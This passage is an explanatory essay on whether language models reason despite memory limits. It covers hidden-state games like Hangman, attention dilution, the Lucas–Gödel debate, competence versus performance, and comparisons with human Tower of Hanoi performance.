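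The low totals are good evidence that the models held no number, but weaker evidence that models can't hold one. The experimenters wrote the reply in which the model supposedly chose a number, so a reasoning model had no turn in which to choose one.

In their second test, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. It still contradicted itself in 158 when the experimenters named the object in every question, so that there was nothing to remember. Most of the failures therefore had a cause other than memory, such as trouble comparing objects consistently.

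The third test used a magic trick in which the model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then move and discard numbers as instructed until two were left, which always match. Without written steps, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials. With them, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time, though a model could also pass by giving the same number twice because it tends to produce that number. Huang and colleagues regard written steps as a way around the missing ability, as a calculator is for arithmetic. That is fair for a test of unaided memory, but ruling out written steps when testing whether a system can reason is like taking away the paper in the multiplication example.

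### Hangman with and without notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's memory between turns depends on the chat software. The host in Hangman has to choose a word and keep to it while the other player guesses letters. A reasoning model can choose a word in its chain of thought, but chat software usually deletes that text before the next turn. In the team's tests, GPT-5.1 (in ChatGPT), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed as hosts in their ordinary chat interfaces.

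For a controlled test, they used two sizes each of the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen3. After four turns, a program copied the conversation into several branches. In one, it asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, it asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed one. To pass, the model had to say yes only to the word it had revealed, and it must not have given the word away earlier. Each model played 50 games in each setup:

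| What the model could use | Games passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% |
| The conversation and an existing memory system | 0–14% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% |

The existing memory systems didn't help because they were designed to store what was said in the conversation, and nobody had said the word. The private note was usually under 100 tokens. The networks were the same in every row, so the failures in the first two rows came from what the software kept. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from the same network and differed because of what the software kept.

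In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Even with a note, Qwen3-32B passed only 18% of these games, compared with 12% without one. It had a strong tendency to tell the student what the illness was.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no system limited to the public conversation can both keep its word secret and stay consistent. If "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the letters so far and the player guesses J, the right answer depends on which word the host chose. But the public text is the same in both cases, so the system must respond the same way.

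This argument proves less than they claim. A program that always chose "jazz" as its secret word could answer every guess correctly from the public text alone, without revealing the word. The argument does show that a system with only the public text can't keep a randomly chosen word that was never written down. It doesn't rule out a network working out the same word from the same opening on every turn, though the models in the experiments rarely managed this.

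### Longer texts and more distractions

A model can access everything in its context window but doesn't use all of it equally well. Researchers have found that models often miss details in the middle of a long text and do better with those near the beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) cites a study of 200,000 simulated conversations in which performance fell by 39% when a task was spread over several turns instead of given in one.

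Adapala's own experiment kept the difficulty of the questions constant and added irrelevant text. Each of the 200 questions required linking several facts, and each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85% right with no added text. Its accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of irrelevant material. If that trend is a straight line, accuracy would be near 70% at half the maximum load of irrelevant text. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scored zero even without distractions, so their results can't be used to measure the effect. This is a single study by an independent researcher, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model.

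Guo and colleagues tested models on puzzles, including the newer Claude Opus 4.5. They attributed the rising error rate to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows, but the spread they measured accounted for only a small part of the rise.

The formula for attention, in which weights grow exponentially with the scores and add up to 1, shows how attention could thin out. Suppose that one relevant token has a score s points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its weight is then

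eˢ / (eˢ + n).

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token if s = 5 | Lead s needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |
| 512,000 | 0.03% | 13.1 |

If the relevant token's attention score leads the others by a fixed amount, the token gets almost no attention in a long text. But the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of irrelevant tokens. Going from 100 irrelevant tokens to a context window the size of K2-Horizon's requires a lead less than three times as large. Whether a network produces such a lead depends on its training.

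Similar material is a worse problem than length alone. If ten other tokens each score one point below the right one, the right token gets about 21% of the weight shared among the eleven, even in a short text. This is a little like Oberauer's finding that people mix up words from the same list, although the human mechanism may be quite different.

Dilution can't fully explain distraction. The remark about five small kiwis in the GSM-Symbolic tests added only a few words to a short problem, yet o1-mini wrongly treated it as relevant.

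Hu and Lewis's n-back results are also hard to reconcile with a simple link between thinly spread attention and poor memory. They measured how much weight each attention head put on the correct earlier letter. The Qwen results fit such a link, since the highest average weight for any head was 72% in the strong Qwen 2 72B and 39% in the weak Qwen 1.5 14B. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the best model they tested, no head averaged more than 9%. Hu and Lewis say they are puzzled by this.

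## What follows from human limits

The second standard reply to the critics starts from the fact that people reason with a working memory of only about four chunks. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. If a tight limit on memory or on the number of steps made a system unable to reason, people could not reason.
2. People can reason.
3. Therefore such a limit does not make a system unable to reason.

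The argument is valid, and both premises are hard to deny. It refutes the direct inference from "this system is bounded" to "this system can't reason". A limit can still rule out particular tasks under particular conditions, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers without paper, but nobody thinks a person who fails at this is unable to reason.

The argument doesn't show that models reason, since a pocket calculator has a small memory too. It also doesn't show that people and models have the same kind of limit. Working memory restricts how many things a person can hold in mind at once, while a fixed number of layers restricts how many steps a network can take before it writes something down. A person can think silently about a problem for an hour. The argument doesn't answer a critic who thinks this difference is what matters, but the proofs about written steps do, because a model that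 writes down its steps can also keep working on a problem.

### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Turing

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before language models existed. It began with a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a set of axioms and rules for arithmetic that a computer program could apply. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

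In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds cannot be machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems follows some formal system F, so it cannot prove F's Gödel sentence G. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must do something that no computer can.

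The usual objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that a person can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. F itself can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. The person's only advantage would be knowing that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. People face a similar limit. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can consistently say so.

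Alan Turing answered this kind of argument in 1950, before Lucas made it. He accepted that every machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. He thought people give wrong answers too often to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. Someone who outdoes one machine on its own G has not outdone every machine, since another machine might get that question right. Language models also make many mistakes, whereas theorems like Gödel's, as Turing had said in a 1947 lecture, apply to machines that never make any. He said in the same lecture that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

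Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that these are slips they correct when someone points them out. That is a fair description of people at their best. However, he judges people by what they could do under good conditions and machines by what they actually do.

### Competence, performance and bounded rationality

In Chomsky's terms, Lucas judges people by their competence and machines by their performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but knows the past tense of "swim". Most people stumble over "The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale" because they run out of memory, although they know every grammatical rule it uses. English speakers who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, on the other hand, don't know the language.

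Psychologists can test whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from something that keeps the ability from showing. Babies drop their toys, but when researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones. They apparently knew that objects fall and merely had poor control of their hands. The same method can confirm a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might be due to their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which ruled out the vocal tract as the explanation.

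Economists had their own ideal reasoner, an agent who compares every option and picks the best. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon objected that real people and organisations have too little time, information and computing power for this. Instead, they "satisfice", searching until they find an option that is good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out its successor, resource-rational analysis, a method for finding the strategy that best balances results against the time and effort of thinking.

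Suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining how things would turn out, and each attempt favors the better option with probability 0.7. Going with the majority of three attempts raises the chance of choosing correctly to 78%, and five attempts raise it to 84%. If the choice is minor or time is short, it is sensible to stop after one attempt and be wrong 30% of the time.

A definition of reasoning by process can't require flawless logic and unlimited memory, because people would fail it. But researchers who are free to assume how much effort thinking takes can make almost any mistake look optimal, so they have to measure that effort separately, for instance by giving people more time and seeing whether they improve.

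### Giving people and machines the same test

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines as psychologists treat babies and chimpanzees, and describes three ways to make a comparison fair. The examples come from neural networks that classify images:

- Researchers can give the machine human limits. A change to a few pixels, too small for the eye to see, can make a network call a cat a dog. One team looked for changes that would still work on networks that received the image through a model of the human retina. The changes they found made the cat look a bit like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
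- They can give people the machine's limits. Networks confidently label some abstract patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd, but a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- They can adapt the task to each. People recognise an object from a small piece of a photo until the piece shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly drops. Networks declined gradually on the same pieces. But the experimenters had selected those pieces by testing people. With pieces selected by testing networks, the networks showed the sudden drop as well.

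Firestone regards one difference as deep because none of the three adjustments could plausibly explain it. Nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different did little or no better than chance, although people find this task trivial.

A similar correction changed the result of a comparison on grammar. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to a distant subject in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". But Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no such preparation. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply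 than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

Experience is much harder to equalise than instructions. The models had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the people had grown up using language to get things done. A few examples in a prompt make the test fairer but don't remove these differences.

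Millière and Rathkopf, the philosophers who wrote that paper, think researchers apply Chomsky's distinction unevenly, readily suspecting that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. One dispute concerns puzzles in which ABC changes to ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

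Millière and Rathkopf also describe the opposite error of dismissing a successful method because people don't use it, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. They judge a method by whether it is general. A table of memorised sums fails on new sums, so it doesn't count as competence at addition, but a general procedure does, even if no person would add that way. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's two hidden pathways for 36 + 59 count as competence to the extent that they work for other numbers.

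A comparison can also be wrong about humans. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an exaggerated view of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but hardly check the human score they assume.

### When logic conflicts with belief

Critics sometimes cite a model's sensitivity to wording and subject matter as proof that it isn't reasoning, since the validity of a logical argument doesn't depend on its subject. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people by the same standard, giving newly written problems to 985 people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

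In the easiest task, people and models had to say what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". Both mostly answered correctly, even when the right answer was absurd. In the second task, they had to judge whether an argument was valid. For example, "All students read; some people who read are professors; therefore some students are professors" is invalid because the professors who read might not be students. People are much more likely to accept an argument with the same invalid form when its conclusion is believable, such as "some students write essays". In a 1983 experiment, they accepted such arguments about 90% of the time. All five models showed the same bias.

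The third task was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

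In the new experiment, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess was right one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better with realistic rules, though this advantage was only marginally significant for two of them. Among wrong answers, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card to which the rule didn't apply.

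An earlier study of the Wason selection task with arbitrary rules found that even academic mathematicians got it right less than half the time. Since mathematicians can reason, this kind of failure doesn't show that a language model can't. But the models' similar mistakes are poor evidence that they think as people do, because they trained on text by people who make these mistakes and may have copied them. Lampinen and colleagues offer another explanation, that believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on belief works well for both people and models in ordinary situations. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

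The models also had to answer without writing any steps first. People who took longer did better on the card task, and one model that was heavily biased on the easiest task became nearly perfect at it after seeing a few worked examples. So the scores are a poor guide to current models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

### How people do on the Tower of Hanoi

The human comparison came up most often in the argument over Apple's puzzle study, in which reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. A reporter for VentureBeat objected that the Apple team had not tested people on the puzzles, so nobody could tell whether people would fail too. Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, but mostly with far fewer disks.

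Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, gave 138 students who didn't know the puzzle a four-disk version and then a five-disk one, with 15 minutes for each. Some moved the disks on a screen. Others had only a picture of the starting position, kept track of the disks in their heads and called out their moves. More people finished when they could see the disks. Those who worked mentally took longer over each move but needed fewer moves, probably because trial and error takes so much effort when you have to remember the result.

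Even with the disks in view, people make many mistakes. Ferguson, Brunsdon and Bradford (2021), in *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age*, tested 348 people aged 10 to 86 on four-disk problems that took between 3 and 10 moves. Each problem was worth as many points as it had moves, but people earned them only if they followed the required route without an error. The average score was 50 out of 104, and the best age group, 18 to 29, averaged 57.

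People do eventually solve the puzzle. Dalton and Ghosal (2018), in *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure*, paid 255 students £1 each time they solved a 31-move variant. Only five solved it during a minute of practice, but all 255 solved it in the next 20 minutes. Once they had found the method, most kept repeating it for the money.

None of these experiments used eight disks, which take 255 moves. A person would need an error rate below about 0.27% per move to have an even chance of making them all without a mistake. Many people would probably fail, but the fairest comparison would be with someone who has pencil and paper but no disks, because a model can look back at everything it has written.

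Seeing the current position helps people more than it seems to have helped the models of 2025. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time and showed them the resulting position, but the models still collapsed at about the same point. The system that completed a million moves also showed its model one position at a time, but it supplied a correct strategy and used repeated votes as well.

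### Marcus's rejoinder

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, concedes that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and calls this a weakness in the case against the models. But people invented computers and calculators because they are bad at long, tedious calculations, and Simon's team had a program that solved the puzzle in 1957. Marcus wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and does not want a system that fails to carry the one just because people sometimes do.

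Marcus is right to ask for more than people can do when judging a product. A company that wants to run a power grid with a model should compare it with the best available software, and the fact that people make mistakes too doesn't excuse the model's errors. But this standard measures usefulness. A calculator does arithmetic without error, and nobody takes that as a sign that it reasons better than the person using it. By setting the standard above human ability, Marcus moves away from the question of whether the models can reason at all.

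Marcus's second point weakens the comparison with humans more than his first. People often fail at such puzzles for lack of memory, but that can't explain the failure of a machine with gigabytes of it. The tests of working memory support this, since models that could repeat 50 digits did badly at sorting cards by a changing rule. When a person and a model both fail with eight disks, the causes are probably different. Iman Mirzadeh, a co-author of the Apple study, told Marcus that the team was troubled because the models still failed when given the algorithm, and that the study never argued that people have no limits.

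That is a good reason to look for the cause of the models' failure, but it doesn't show that the architecture is the cause. Later models with the same basic design carried out much longer chains of steps, which suggests that the cause was training.

### Where people and models still differ

Another objection is that models fail where people don't. Firestone mentions systems that solved college mathematics but could not add seven ones. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its games strongly supported this objection, but by December the gap between models and people on them had mostly closed. Performance is still uneven, and GPT-6 Astra wrongly labeled two solvable physics problems impossible. Such failures are evidence that models work differently from people, but they don't show that models can't reason, just as failing to repeat 50 digits doesn't show that a person can't.

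Critics also say that people notice when they lose track and start writing things down. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a case in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, missed its own error. While solving the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 at move 23. It made another 40 moves and then stated that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. In Fansher and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who forgot where the disks were could say so and look at the experimenter's screen.

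The part about the pencil is out of date, because reasoning models write out their steps without being asked. The part about noticing still has some force. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles because they implicitly recognised that they could not finish, but a shorter answer is weak evidence of that. The First Proof results are mixed. One system spent a whole answer trying to prove something false, but Anthropic's Siege declined to answer half the problems, as a stuck mathematician should.

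People often misjudge their own performance too. After a minute of practice, the students in Dalton and Ghosal's study predicted how many times they would solve the puzzle, and lost money for every miss. Of the 249 in the final sample, 116 guessed too high, 114 too low and 19 exactly right.

The best-supported objection today is that people keep learning. In *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (2024), Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues had 26 students solve the four-disk puzzle 18 times in a row. The students soon got faster and gradually needed fewer moves. The same laboratory had earlier found that people kept such gains for at least a day or two. A model can also improve within a conversation, but the gains last only as long as the text or saved notes that record them.

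Reasoning does not require lasting memory, however. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy, and he lost almost all ability to form lasting memories of new events. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than before the operation. He could follow an argument and work out a problem, then forget within minutes that he had done so. He could still learn some new skills through practice, which a model with frozen weights cannot do until its developer trains it again.
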